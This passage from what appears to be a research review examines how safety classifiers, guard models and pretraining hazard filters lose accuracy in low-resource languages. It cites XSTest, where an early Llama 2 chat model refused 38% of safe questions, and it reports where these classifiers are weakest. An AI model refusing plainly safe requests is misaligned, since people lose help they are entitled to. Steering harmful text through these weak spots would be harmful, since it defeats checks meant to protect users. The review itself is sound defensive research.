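Experiments on ordinary text classification give a similar number. Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, sorted news articles and tweets in African languages with a simple classifier that passed uncertain cases to a person. They aimed to keep the correct label among the classifier's candidates 90% of the time. One threshold for all languages met that target on average but reached only 77.5% for Somali news. Separate thresholds brought every language to about 90%. They recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language, because results with 20 varied too much from sample to sample.

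Their examples could be any articles or tweets, but a hazard filter needs hazardous ones. In *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, Keenable counts 122 languages that each make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. At 100 documents per language, covering them all would take 12,200 hazardous documents, not far short of the 15,231 biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues started from.

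If one Swahili page in 10,000 were hazardous, someone would have to read about a million random pages to find 100 hazardous ones. Reading only the pages that the classifier scores highest is much quicker, but it leaves out the hazardous pages with low scores, which the new threshold is meant to catch. The developer would then set the threshold too high and mistakenly believe that recall was 95%. Using translated English documents would cause a similar problem if they are easier to classify than documents that Swahili speakers wrote.

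The examples also have to resemble the text that will be filtered. When Vangala and Vangala set their thresholds on one official portion of the tweet dataset and tested them on another, Moroccan Arabic reached 79.8% instead of 90%. It reached 90% when they mixed the two portions and split them at random. So a threshold set on hazardous Russian journal articles might be wrong for Russian forum posts.

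A filter with separate thresholds for different languages must also identify the language of every document, and automatic language identification is weaker for low-resource languages. If the pipeline misidentified a hazardous Swahili page as English, it would apply the English threshold, and the page could pass the filter because its score is lower than a comparable English page's.

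## The same kind of test with harmless prompts that look harmful

Balani and Panda call plainly harmless prompts, like those in the 23-language test, easy negatives. A hard negative is a harmless prompt that closely resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

Balani and Panda tested both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful in the same languages. They concluded that the main fault in low-resource languages is a weaker signal for harm, which leaves the classifier less able to separate harmful from harmless prompts, so a new threshold cannot fully repair it. Aziz and colleagues instead found mainly a threshold shift.

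### An English probe and two sets of prompts

Balani and Panda ran English prompts through Qwen2.5-7B and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The probe was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the 3,584 numbers in a prompt's activations into a probability of harm. They then applied it to translations of the prompts into nine languages: Spanish, French, Mandarin, Hindi, Vietnamese, Arabic, Telugu, Swahili and Amharic.

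They did this with two sets of prompts, training a separate probe for each. Each set has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. In the easy set, the harmful prompts come from AdvBench, a collection of direct requests for dangerous help, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca. In the hard set, every prompt comes from XSTest. A classifier given only the length of each prompt had an AUROC of 0.69 on the easy set and 0.53 on the hard set, so length alone partly separates harmful from harmless prompts in the easy set.

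*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether chatbots refuse too much. It has 250 safe English questions, about things like killing time, the definition of LSD or violence in video games, that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". One early version of the chat model Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright, which Röttger and colleagues attributed to oversensitivity to words like "kill".

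Balani and Panda describe the 200 harmful prompts in their hard set as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", but that describes the other 250 prompts. The mistake is probably only in the wording. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, and the English probe separated the two groups almost perfectly, which would be surprising if both were safe.

### Large losses in three languages

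The table gives the AUROC in each language for Qwen and for a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B. The last column, calculated from the Qwen figures, gives the share of hard negatives that a filter would remove if its threshold caught 95% of the harmful items. The calculation assumes that scores for harmful items and hard negatives are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, hard | Hard negatives removed at 95% recall |
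|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1% |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 3% |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 5% |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 10% |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 18% |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 20% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 33% |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 70% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 92% |

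With easy negatives, Qwen's AUROC was at least 0.977 in every language. With hard negatives, it fell by an average of 0.28 in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic, and by less than 0.07 in each of the other languages. Aya showed nearly the same pattern, with an average loss of 0.25 in the three low-resource languages, but its AUROC in Amharic was only 0.912 even with easy negatives.

Chance could move these figures by several hundredths, which is too little to close the gap. The 95% confidence interval is 0.73 to 0.84 for Swahili and 0.50 to 0.60 for Amharic, where the probe may be no better than guessing. The interval for Telugu, 0.67 to 0.90, is about twice as wide as expected from 450 prompts, and Balani and Panda don't explain why.

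The paper describes the transfer to high-resource languages as largely stable, but even the smaller losses would affect a filter. A filter set to catch 95% of harmful items would remove about 18% of the harmless prompts that look harmful in Mandarin and a third in Hindi, compared with 1% in English.

Real classifiers can do worse than this calculation suggests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier on English prompts. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the classifier caught 30% of the harmful ones, while the same normal-curve assumption predicts 45%.

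### Translation quality

The prompts went through NLLB-200-distilled-600M, a small translation model, so poor translations could have caused the losses. To check, Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping runs of characters. Three languages scored almost the same, but their losses on Qwen were very different:

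- Telugu: chrF 68.6, loss 0.208
- Arabic: chrF 67.7, loss 0.039
- Vietnamese: chrF 67.6, loss 0.019

So overall translation quality cannot explain why Telugu did so much worse than the other two. It may still explain part of the result for Amharic, which had the lowest chrF (55.5) and the largest loss.

A chrF score also covers whole sentences, while the label of an XSTest prompt often depends on one or two words. Suppose the translation model turns "kill a Python process" into Telugu using a verb that applies only to living things. The back-translation could be perfect English, but a Telugu reader would see a strange sentence about killing, and the label "harmless" would be doubtful. A careful translation can also remove the ambiguity that makes a prompt difficult, for example when a language has different words for "coke" the soft drink and "coke" the drug. Only speakers of each language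 could tell how often either happened.

Balani and Panda also measured the correlation between resource tier and loss after controlling for chrF. It was 0.70 in Qwen (p = 0.038) and 0.71 in Aya (p = 0.032). These p-values match a formula that leaves out the control variable. Including it gives p-values of about 0.056 and 0.049, so the result is borderline.

### Tokenizer fertility

Tokenizers also split words in low-resource languages into more pieces, which might spread out or blur the signal that reaches the final token. Balani and Panda measured fertility (tokens per word) using the word count of the English original, so their measure also works for languages written without spaces. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) uses the word count of the translation itself.

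| Language | Fertility, Qwen | AUROC loss, Qwen | Fertility, Aya | AUROC loss, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 1.07 | 0.035 | 1.15 | 0.023 |
| Hindi | 5.34 | 0.069 | 3.93 | 0.019 |
| Amharic | 5.16 | 0.416 | 8.06 | 0.365 |
| Telugu | 8.19 | 0.208 | 9.19 | 0.173 |

Across all nine languages, fertility correlates with the loss at 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya. Accounting for fertility as well as chrF cuts the correlation between tier and loss from 0.70 to 0.28 in Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.42 in Aya. After that, neither tier nor fertility is statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of tier and fertility, which mostly rise together.

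Hindi is the clearest exception. Qwen splits Hindi words slightly more than Amharic ones, but the loss in Hindi was a sixth as large. Amharic does not fit well either, because Aya splits it into many more pieces than Qwen does but lost a little less.

A larger comparison suggests that a language's share of the web and its fertility both matter. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied a different direction in Qwen3-32B, the one that separates the model's normal assistant manner from role-play. They computed it separately in English and 30 other languages. Its cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.38 in Swahili to 0.91 in Spanish. Each factor helped predict that cosine when the other was held constant, with similar strength.

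Evidence that higher fertility goes with lower accuracy is mixed. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports this link across 16 African languages and 10 models, but it was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, fine-tuned three small models on Nepali written in Latin letters. Gemma-2-2B, whose tokenizer split the words least, did worst on every measure. Fertility is easy to compute without labels, so a developer could use it to choose which languages to test first, but a low value doesn't show that a classifier works.

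### Other differences between the two tests

Balani and Panda's two conditions take their harmful prompts from different datasets, AdvBench in one and XSTest in the other, although the paper says the conditions differ only in how far wording gives away meaning. An English experiment suggests that the source of the harmful prompts matters. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. The probes separated new, bluntly worded AdvBench prompts from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. The AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that shared a topic and a similar form. The test seems to become hard when harmful and harmless prompts resemble each other, so replacing only the harmless prompts may not be enough.

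The layer also differed between the two sets. For each set, Balani and Panda used the layer with the best English AUROC, which in Qwen was layer 13 for the easy set and layer 23 for the hard set. The best layer for English may not be the best for Amharic. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, studied the direction for refusing harmful requests in a larger Qwen model. The best layer for English was layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. Part of the Amharic loss could therefore come from using the wrong layer. Testing both sets at both layers would show how much, but Balani and Panda report each set only at the layer chosen for it.

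The prompts in the nine languages were also translations of the 450 prompts used to train the English probe. A probe with thousands of weights can fit 450 examples exactly, and a good French translation probably has activations close to those of its English original. This overlap should raise scores, so it cannot have caused the collapse in Amharic. It may have made the French and Spanish scores higher than they would be on new prompts, which would exaggerate the difference between the tiers.

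### Harm in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

In August 2026, Oppong and colleagues reported an even weaker signal in four African languages, where the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the English direction had nearly vanished. A pure threshold shift would lower all of a language's scores equally, leaving the gap at 100% of its English size. The table gives the gap's actual size for the literal translations.

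| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Native speakers also rewrote the harmful questions with local expressions and references, but this changed little. The Swahili figure for Llama went from 27.3% to 27.7%, and the directions from harmless to harmful for the two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 in every case.

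These figures measure only differences along the English direction. Harmful and harmless Swahili prompts could still differ clearly along another direction, which an English-trained classifier would miss but one trained on Swahili labels could use. Oppong and colleagues also did not include a language with moderate resources for comparison. The same measure might give a low figure in a language such as Hindi, where Balani and Panda found that the probe still works fairly well.

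Ivanova measured separation with the silhouette score, which does not depend on one direction. It compares how close each prompt is to others of its own class and to those of the other class, and a score near 0 means the classes overlap heavily. The score was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, so separation can weaken even with easy negatives. A trained classifier can still have a good AUROC when the silhouette score is low, because it can ignore the many parts of the activations unrelated to harm.

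### What the two sides still disagree about

The two teams disagree much less once it is clear which kind of harmless prompt the classifier is tested against. Both found that a classifier trained on English or other high-resource languages ranks dangerous requests above plainly harmless ones in Swahili and Amharic. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that scores can weaken as well as shift, and that weak separation in some settings may require retraining the model. Balani and Panda accept that a weak signal can still support a useful threshold, which would explain why resetting the threshold helped.

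A model can also have both faults at once. Yoo and colleagues found that ordinary assistant replies in all 30 other languages fell below a threshold set on English. Ordinary and role-playing replies also tended to be closer together in languages with less web text.

It is unclear why the English probe fails on hard negatives. The model's activations may not distinguish them from harmful prompts in Amharic, or they may do so in a form that the weights learned from English do not detect. Amharic labels would help only in the second case. In the first, the developer needs a better encoder or a way to avoid classifying Amharic text directly.

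Balani and Panda already have the data for a first experiment, with 450 labelled hard prompts in each language and activations from every layer. They could train a probe on four fifths of the Amharic prompts, test it on the rest, and rotate until every prompt had been in the test portion. They got 0.997 in English this way. Each unsafe prompt would have to stay in the same portion as its safe counterpart, so that the probe could not train on a near copy of a test prompt. A score well above 0.9 would show that the activations distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. A score near 0.56 at every layer would suggest that they don't, or that the translations destroyed the distinction.

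Native speakers would need to write or correct the prompts to rule out translation as the cause. A stronger version would also use the same harmful prompts in both conditions, comparing them with plainly harmless prompts in one and with harmless prompts on the same subjects in the other. The experiment looks worthwhile because, in English, training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it.

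### Ordinary biology papers

A pretraining filter processes many hard negatives, because ordinary biology papers resemble dangerous ones in form and vocabulary. Easy negatives, such as recipes and football reports, are far more common in a web corpus, but a classifier can recognize them as harmless by their topic.

In a two-stage filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built, the classifier receives only documents that contain the keywords, so most of the harmless documents it classifies are hard to tell from harmful ones. A high AUROC against random Swahili web pages would therefore be weak evidence that such a classifier performs well in Swahili.

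In an invented example, a Swahili corpus has 10,000 ordinary biology and medical pages and 100 hazardous ones, and the classifier separates them as well as Qwen's probe separated the hard Swahili prompts. Under the same normal-curve assumption, catching 95 of the hazardous pages means removing about 7,000 ordinary ones. If the developer will accept losing only 500 ordinary pages, the classifier catches about 30 hazardous ones. With the separation the probe had in English, it would catch about 99 while removing the same 500 ordinary pages.

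Some developers might accept the loss of 7,000 pages, since the language model can still learn biology from English text. But the loss would hurt Swahili speakers with medical questions, because the model would have seen much less Swahili text about health.

XSTest is only a rough guide to what would happen with papers. Papers could be easier to classify, because a paper has thousands of words of evidence, while an XSTest prompt is one sentence whose label may depend on a single word. They could also be harder, because judging whether a virology method is dangerous takes expertise, while telling a Python process from a person takes only everyday knowledge. Schwarz's pairs are closer to the filter's problem, since both requests in a pair concern the same subject and only one asks for something harmful. On those pairs, probes trained with easy negatives did badly even in English. At their original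 thresholds, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones.

Developers therefore need ordinary biology papers among their harmless English examples before they test other languages. Ordinary biology pages in Swahili are much easier to find than hazardous ones, and people without security expertise can collect them. If the filter removes a much larger share of these pages than of comparable English ones, it is probably discarding harmless science. A low removal rate is harder to interpret, because a threshold shift could lower the scores of ordinary and hazardous pages alike.

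## Safety classifiers trained on several languages

Balani and Panda did not test whether Amharic labels would improve their English-trained probe. Other researchers have trained several kinds of safety classifier on more than one language and measured the gain, though apparently not for a classifier that detects weapons documents.

### One detector trained three ways

The cleanest comparison concerns hallucinations, which are wrong answers that a language model states as fact. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four language models factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They trained a detector to predict whether each answer was wrong. The detector is a small network with one hidden layer, and its input is the activations of the model's last layer at the first word piece of the answer.

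The detector was trained on the test language, on English alone, or on all five languages together. The table gives the AUROC for questions about capitals, such as the county seat of an American county, averaged over the four models.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
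| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Trained only on English labels, the detector was hardly better than guessing in Urdu. Datta and colleagues reported losses of more than 19% in German and 34% in Urdu, but those figures match the drop divided by the lower score. As a share of the same-language score, the losses are 16% and 26%. Training on all five languages recovered nearly all of the loss but lowered the English AUROC from 0.80 to 0.78.

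A threshold shift cannot explain these losses, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The activations were informative, since a detector trained on Urdu reached 0.70. In an example from Datta and colleagues, a single number is around −5 for wrong answers and 5 for right ones in English, but around 10 for wrong answers and −10 for right ones in Urdu. Each language is easy to classify by itself, but a rule learned from English gets almost every Urdu answer wrong.

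In that example, a classifier that only multiplies the number by a weight would fail even when trained on both languages, because the wrong answers lie at −5 and 10 and the right ones at −10 and 5. A network with a hidden layer can learn to treat the two ranges differently. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, some of which indicate the language, so a classifier trained on several languages has more ways to fit all of those languages.

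The loss was much smaller on multiple-choice exam questions. On science questions in Bengali, the detector trained on English reached 0.62 and the one trained on Bengali reached 0.64. One possible reason is that the models began these answers with a letter from A to D in every language, whereas they answered the questions about capitals in the language of the question. The activations at the start of the exam answers may therefore have been more alike across languages.

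GPT-4o-mini translated the questions about capitals from English, which complicates the comparison in two ways. First, a program marked an answer as correct if it contained the translated reference answer. People agreed with its marks 90% of the time in English but 80% in Urdu, and the disagreements often arose because a name had several spellings. These errors lower the Urdu scores under all three kinds of training. Second, if the team drew the test questions separately for each language, the detector trained on all five languages may have seen the English version of an Urdu test question, which would give it an advantage.

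### From two training languages to twelve

In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a guard model, which is a classifier that checks chatbot prompts and responses for harmful content. They used 386,661 examples in nine languages. Most came from an English collection, which they translated with Google's translation service.

NVIDIA had already trained an English guard on the same base model. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each version caught. The middle version adds only translated examples in eight languages. The final version also adds examples rewritten for other cultures and prompts designed to get around safety training, and it uses stricter quality checks.

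| Test set and language | English guard | With translated examples | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, English | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| MultiJail, Thai | 46% | 87% | 91% |
| Aya red-teaming, English | 81% | 81% | 90% |
| Aya red-teaming, Arabic | 28% | 86% | 94% |
| XSafety, English | 70% | 71% | 81% |
| XSafety, Japanese | 11% | 40% | 50% |

Training on the translated examples roughly doubled recall in Thai and tripled it in Arabic, while English recall barely changed. The final version was also trained on Japanese examples but still missed half of the harmful Japanese prompts in XSafety.

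These three test sets seem to contain only harmful prompts outside English, because the published F1 and recall figures imply 100% precision for every guard. They therefore show how many harmful prompts a guard caught, but not how well it separated them from harmless ones. Part of the English guard's loss could be a threshold shift, which a few labelled examples per language might have corrected. Such a shift could also explain why training on extra languages helped so much more here than in the text-quality experiments, which kept a fixed share of each language's text.

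Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training languages and tested each version on 17 languages. The table gives the average F1 for prompts on their own test set and on PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual set from another team.

| Training languages | Languages added | CultureGuard test set | PolyGuardPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | English, Hindi | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese | 84.3 | 78.6 |
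| 6 | Spanish, Chinese | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| 9 | German, French, Thai | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| 12 | Italian, Korean, Dutch | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Most of the gain came from increasing the number of languages from two to four. Eight more languages added one point on the first test set and less than half a point on the second. The experiment did not include a version trained on English alone, so it does not show how much Hindi contributed.

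The 17 test languages include the training languages, so the averages mix languages with and without labels. But Arabic and Japanese can't account for the whole gain between two and four training languages. The average rose by 5.2 points, which is 88 points in total across the 17 languages, so these two would have had to gain an average of 44 points. The English guard already scored 57 in Arabic and 50 in Japanese, and the nine-language guards scored about 85 in both, which is only about 28 and 35 points higher.

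The same service translated the CultureGuard test set and the training examples, so the classifier may have learned patterns in that service's translations as well as the languages. The gain also appeared on RTP-LX, another test set, which people translated by hand. Arabic F1 was 24.5 with the English guard and 85.9 with the version trained with added translated examples.

### Choosing training languages by cluster

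Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, chose a few training languages by grouping languages that the encoder XLM-RoBERTa places close together. They translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, ran the translations through the encoder and averaged the vectors for each language. They then used k-means clustering to sort the 100 averages into eight groups.

Because every language had the same prompts, the averages differ mainly in the language part of the vector (*l* in the earlier formula). A classifier trained on one language in a cluster should therefore have only a small threshold shift in the others. But similar averages do not guarantee that individual prompts are in the right places, so the method offers less protection against loss of separation.

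Bansal and Mishra's choice of eight clusters is hard to follow. They say they picked the number with the highest inertia, the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters. With k-means, the lowest achievable inertia cannot rise as the number of clusters increases, so it is highest with one cluster.

The researchers chose one or two languages from each cluster, 13 in all: English, Spanish, German, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. They call them all high-resource, although Swahili makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and fine-tuned the whole encoder on the result.

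Bansal and Mishra also tested whether training on a large language can replace training on a smaller, related one. On Assamese, a model trained on Assamese had an average F1 of 84.65, and one trained on Hindi had 83.91. On Sindhi, the model trained on Hindi scored slightly higher than the one trained on Sindhi, 86.11 against 85.59. The Hindi model also did much better than the Sindhi model across the cluster of 15 languages of the Indian subcontinent, averaging 85.62 against 78.03. A model trained on Kannada averaged 84.84.

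The Assamese and Sindhi training examples were machine translations, as were the tests. The experiment therefore compares Hindi translations with Assamese ones. The Hindi translations are probably better, and the encoder also handles Hindi better, so examples written by Assamese speakers might still help. The results support using labels in a language with plenty of text, which should favour English, but Bansal and Mishra did not include a model trained only on English in this comparison.

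Training on a language from another cluster lowered the average score by about 1 to 4 points. On the Indian languages, a model trained on Hindi averaged 86.26 and one trained on Chinese averaged 82.68. On the East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese model averaged 85.83 and the Hindi model 85.07. A model trained on both had the highest average in each group, with 87.61 on the Indian languages and 87.36 on the East and Southeast Asian ones.

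These averages favor classifiers that flag more prompts, because three of the six test sets (HarmBench, StrongReject and Redteam2k) contain only harmful prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on those three. F1 on such a set equals 2*R*/(1 + *R*), where *R* is recall, so the larger CREST model's F1 of 86.9 on English HarmBench corresponds to a recall of only 77%.

JBB-Behaviors is a stricter test, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. A classifier that flags every prompt scores 66.7 on it. On the Indian languages, adding Chinese to the Hindi training data raised recall on HarmBench from 80% to 86% but lowered the JBB-Behaviors score from 72.4 to 69.9. So at least part of the gain from the second language seems to come from flagging more prompts, rather than from better distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

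### Languages with no training labels

Bansal and Mishra tested the final classifier on 11 languages that they left out of training and consider low-resource. The table gives the larger model's average F1 over the six test sets and its F1 on JBB-Behaviors alone.

| Language | Six test sets | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 74.4 |
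| Galician | 86.1 | 77.9 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | 84.0 | 72.7 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 75.0 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Pashto | 83.6 | 73.7 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 74.4 |

The 11 languages averaged 84.8, 1.6 points below English. The loss was larger on JBB-Behaviors, where English scored 11 points above what a classifier would get by flagging everything, the other languages averaged 7 points above that baseline, and Thai scored 2 points above it. This fits what Balani and Panda found with hard negatives, though the losses here are smaller.

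Recall also fell more than the averages show. On StrongReject, the larger model caught 93% of harmful prompts in English and 84% in Hausa, so it missed more than twice as many. The smaller model, with about half as many parameters, caught 96% in English and 76% in Hausa.

The non-English versions of these six test sets are all machine translations, which probably makes transfer look better than it is. A translated prompt keeps the subject and much of the phrasing of the English original, while a Hausa speaker writing their own prompt might use slang, local names or a mixture of languages. Translation programs also tend to choose common, standard words, which an encoder is most likely to have learned. When the training examples are translations too, the classifier is tested on the same kind of language it learned from.

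Bansal and Mishra acknowledge the problem and point to weaker results on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a human-collected dataset that was not translated from English. The larger CREST model had an F1 of 56.8 on it, and the smaller one had 69.4. The low scores may reflect unfamiliar subjects as well as unfamiliar language.

Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, tested transfer between more closely related languages. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on English and ten languages of the Indian subcontinent, with about 25,000 training examples per language, and tested it on six other languages. They translated the training and test examples with Google's translation service. The table gives F1 scores for prompts and for chatbot responses.

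| Language | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 11 training languages | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Nepali | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Assamese | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Maithili | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Sanskrit | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Dogri | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Konkani | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Bramhecha and colleagues describe the loss as marginal, at about 4% to 8%. For Konkani prompts, the loss is 13 points and the error rate is about twice that of the training languages.

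A likely explanation for the order is the amount of text the model had learned from in each language, since Nepali and Assamese have much more text online than Konkani and Dogri. Relatedness does not explain it, because all six languages belong to the same branch as Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and Konkani came last although Marathi, a very close relative, was in the training set. The translations into Konkani and Dogri may also be worse, which would make some of the test labels wrong. The experiment did not include a model trained on English alone, so it doesn't measure how much the ten extra languages helped.

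Bramhecha and colleagues also ran the guard on XSTest, the source of Balani and Panda's hard prompts. They report that it flagged none of the safe prompts and 58.57% of the unsafe ones. But their percentages match a test with 449 prompts counted as unsafe and only one as safe. If the guard flagged 263 of the 449 unsafe prompts, that gives the reported 58.57%, overall accuracy of 58.67% (264 of 450) and overall refusal rate of 58.44% (263 of 450).

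If the team used XSTest's usual 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts and the guard flagged 263 of them, at least 63 of the flagged prompts were safe, about a quarter of all the safe ones. The reported false alarm rate of zero is therefore no evidence that the guard can handle safe prompts that look unsafe.

### Toxicity labels for nine languages

A developer can also collect labels in the target language. Early evidence on how many are needed comes from hate speech detection. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for five languages other than English. A small number of target-language labels was enough for strong performance, and the benefit of adding more fell exponentially. Training on English first could replace some of the target-language labels and also helped the classifiers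 generalise.

This favours spreading labels over many languages. Suppose every 200 labels halve the remaining gap to the best possible score. A developer who uses 600 labels on one language would close about 88% of its gap, while the same labels spread over three languages would close half the gap in each. However, a few hundred hazardous documents in Swahili would be much harder to collect than hate speech, which is common enough that annotators can find examples in most large languages.

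At least one large pretraining filter uses labels in several languages. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026) trained open language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them not in English. Before training, they removed toxic web pages in nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese.

The longer technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes how the filter works. XLM-RoBERTa turns each page into a vector, from which a separate small network for each language computes a toxicity score. The training labels came from PleIAs, a collection of texts rated for violence and for racial, sexual, religious and disability bias. For Chinese, the team added social media comments labelled for sexism. Because toxic examples were scarce, the team counted a text as toxic if it had any score above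 zero, and removed harmless examples until the training set was half toxic and half harmless.

They then removed the 5% of pages with the highest scores in each language. Scores from separate networks are not comparable between languages, so removing a fixed share is more practical than applying a common threshold, though it works poorly for languages with unusually much or little toxic text. The technical report shows how the scores are distributed in each language but doesn't give the filter's recall or false-positive rates, so it is hard to judge how much toxic text the filter missed.

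The corpus covered 1,811 languages, and about 1,800 of them had no toxicity classifier. The team filtered for quality in the 20 largest languages other than English, eight of which also had a toxicity classifier. For the remaining languages, they kept a random third of the unfiltered web text, or a tenth in the last stages of training, to preserve the natural proportions between languages. A toxic Swahili page was therefore as likely to stay in the corpus as any other Swahili page, so the sampling reduced the number of toxic pages but not their share.

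The team gave scarcity as the reason, since web text drops off quickly beyond the largest languages. Mistakenly removing 5% of a small language's text would also do more harm than removing 5% of French text, though a developer might accept that loss in a weapons filter.

A single network trained on the labels of all nine languages could also have scored Swedish or Swahili pages, since every page passes through the same encoder. The results from CREST and IndicGuard suggest that it might work moderately well in languages the encoder was trained on. But XLM-RoBERTa was trained on only about 100 languages, so the developer would need a different encoder for some 1,700 of the languages in the corpus. mmBERT covers about as many languages as the Apertus corpus, but it was trained on very little text in most of them.

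## Translating the labels or translating the documents

Joshi and colleagues, Bansal and Mishra, and Bramhecha and colleagues extended their safety classifiers to new languages by translating labelled English examples and training on the translations, a method called translate-train. In the alternative, translate-test, the developer keeps an English classifier, translates every incoming document into English and scores the translation.

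| | Translate-train | Translate-test |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer translates | The labelled English examples | Every document the filter has to judge |
| When | Once, before training | Whenever new documents arrive |
| Classifier | Multilingual | English |
| Translation cost grows with | Number of examples × number of languages | Size of the corpus |
| Main weakness | The encoder may know the language badly | The translator may know the language badly |

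One badly translated training example changes the classifier only slightly, because thousands of others outweigh it, but a badly translated hazardous document can pass the filter. Translating documents into English before classifying them (translate-test) therefore requires a better translator than translating the training data does, but it lets the developer use the best English classifier available, including one already built for weapons documents.

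### The study that revived translate-test

For years most researchers treated translate-test as a weak baseline or left it out of their comparisons. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, argued that earlier studies had put it at a disadvantage. Those studies mostly used the translations supplied with a benchmark, and they trained the classifier on human-written English but tested it on machine-translated English.

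The team compared the methods on six tasks and translated with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. The multilingual classifier was XLM-RoBERTa. The English classifier was RoBERTa, which is the same size and has a similar design. The team also tried DeBERTa, a stronger English model.

Better translations helped translate-test much more than translate-train. Replacing XNLI's official translations with NLLB's raised accuracy from 76.8% to 79.9% with translate-test and from 83.3% to 83.5% with translate-train. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two gains, but its tables are clear.) On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, the official translations were 3 points better than NLLB's. These differences in translation quality partly explain why one earlier study ranked translate-test first and another ranked it last.

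The team then translated each English training example into another language and back, and trained on these versions along with the originals, so the classifier learned from the same kind of translated English it would be tested on. This raised XNLI accuracy from 79.9% to 85.2% and added 1.2 to 2.6 points on four other tasks.

They also tuned the translator, NLLB, on the task's own training text so that its English would resemble that text, and trained it to translate all the sentences of an example together. On XNLI, the adapted translator alone reached 83.8%. Combining it with the round-trip examples gave 85.9%, little more than the round-trip examples alone, probably because both methods correct the same fault.

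The table gives accuracy averaged over each task's languages. The last two columns use both corrections.

| Task | No translation, XLM-RoBERTa | Translate-train, XLM-RoBERTa | Translate-test, RoBERTa | Translate-test, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (inference) | 80.1% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| PAWS-X (spotting paraphrases) | 87.1% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
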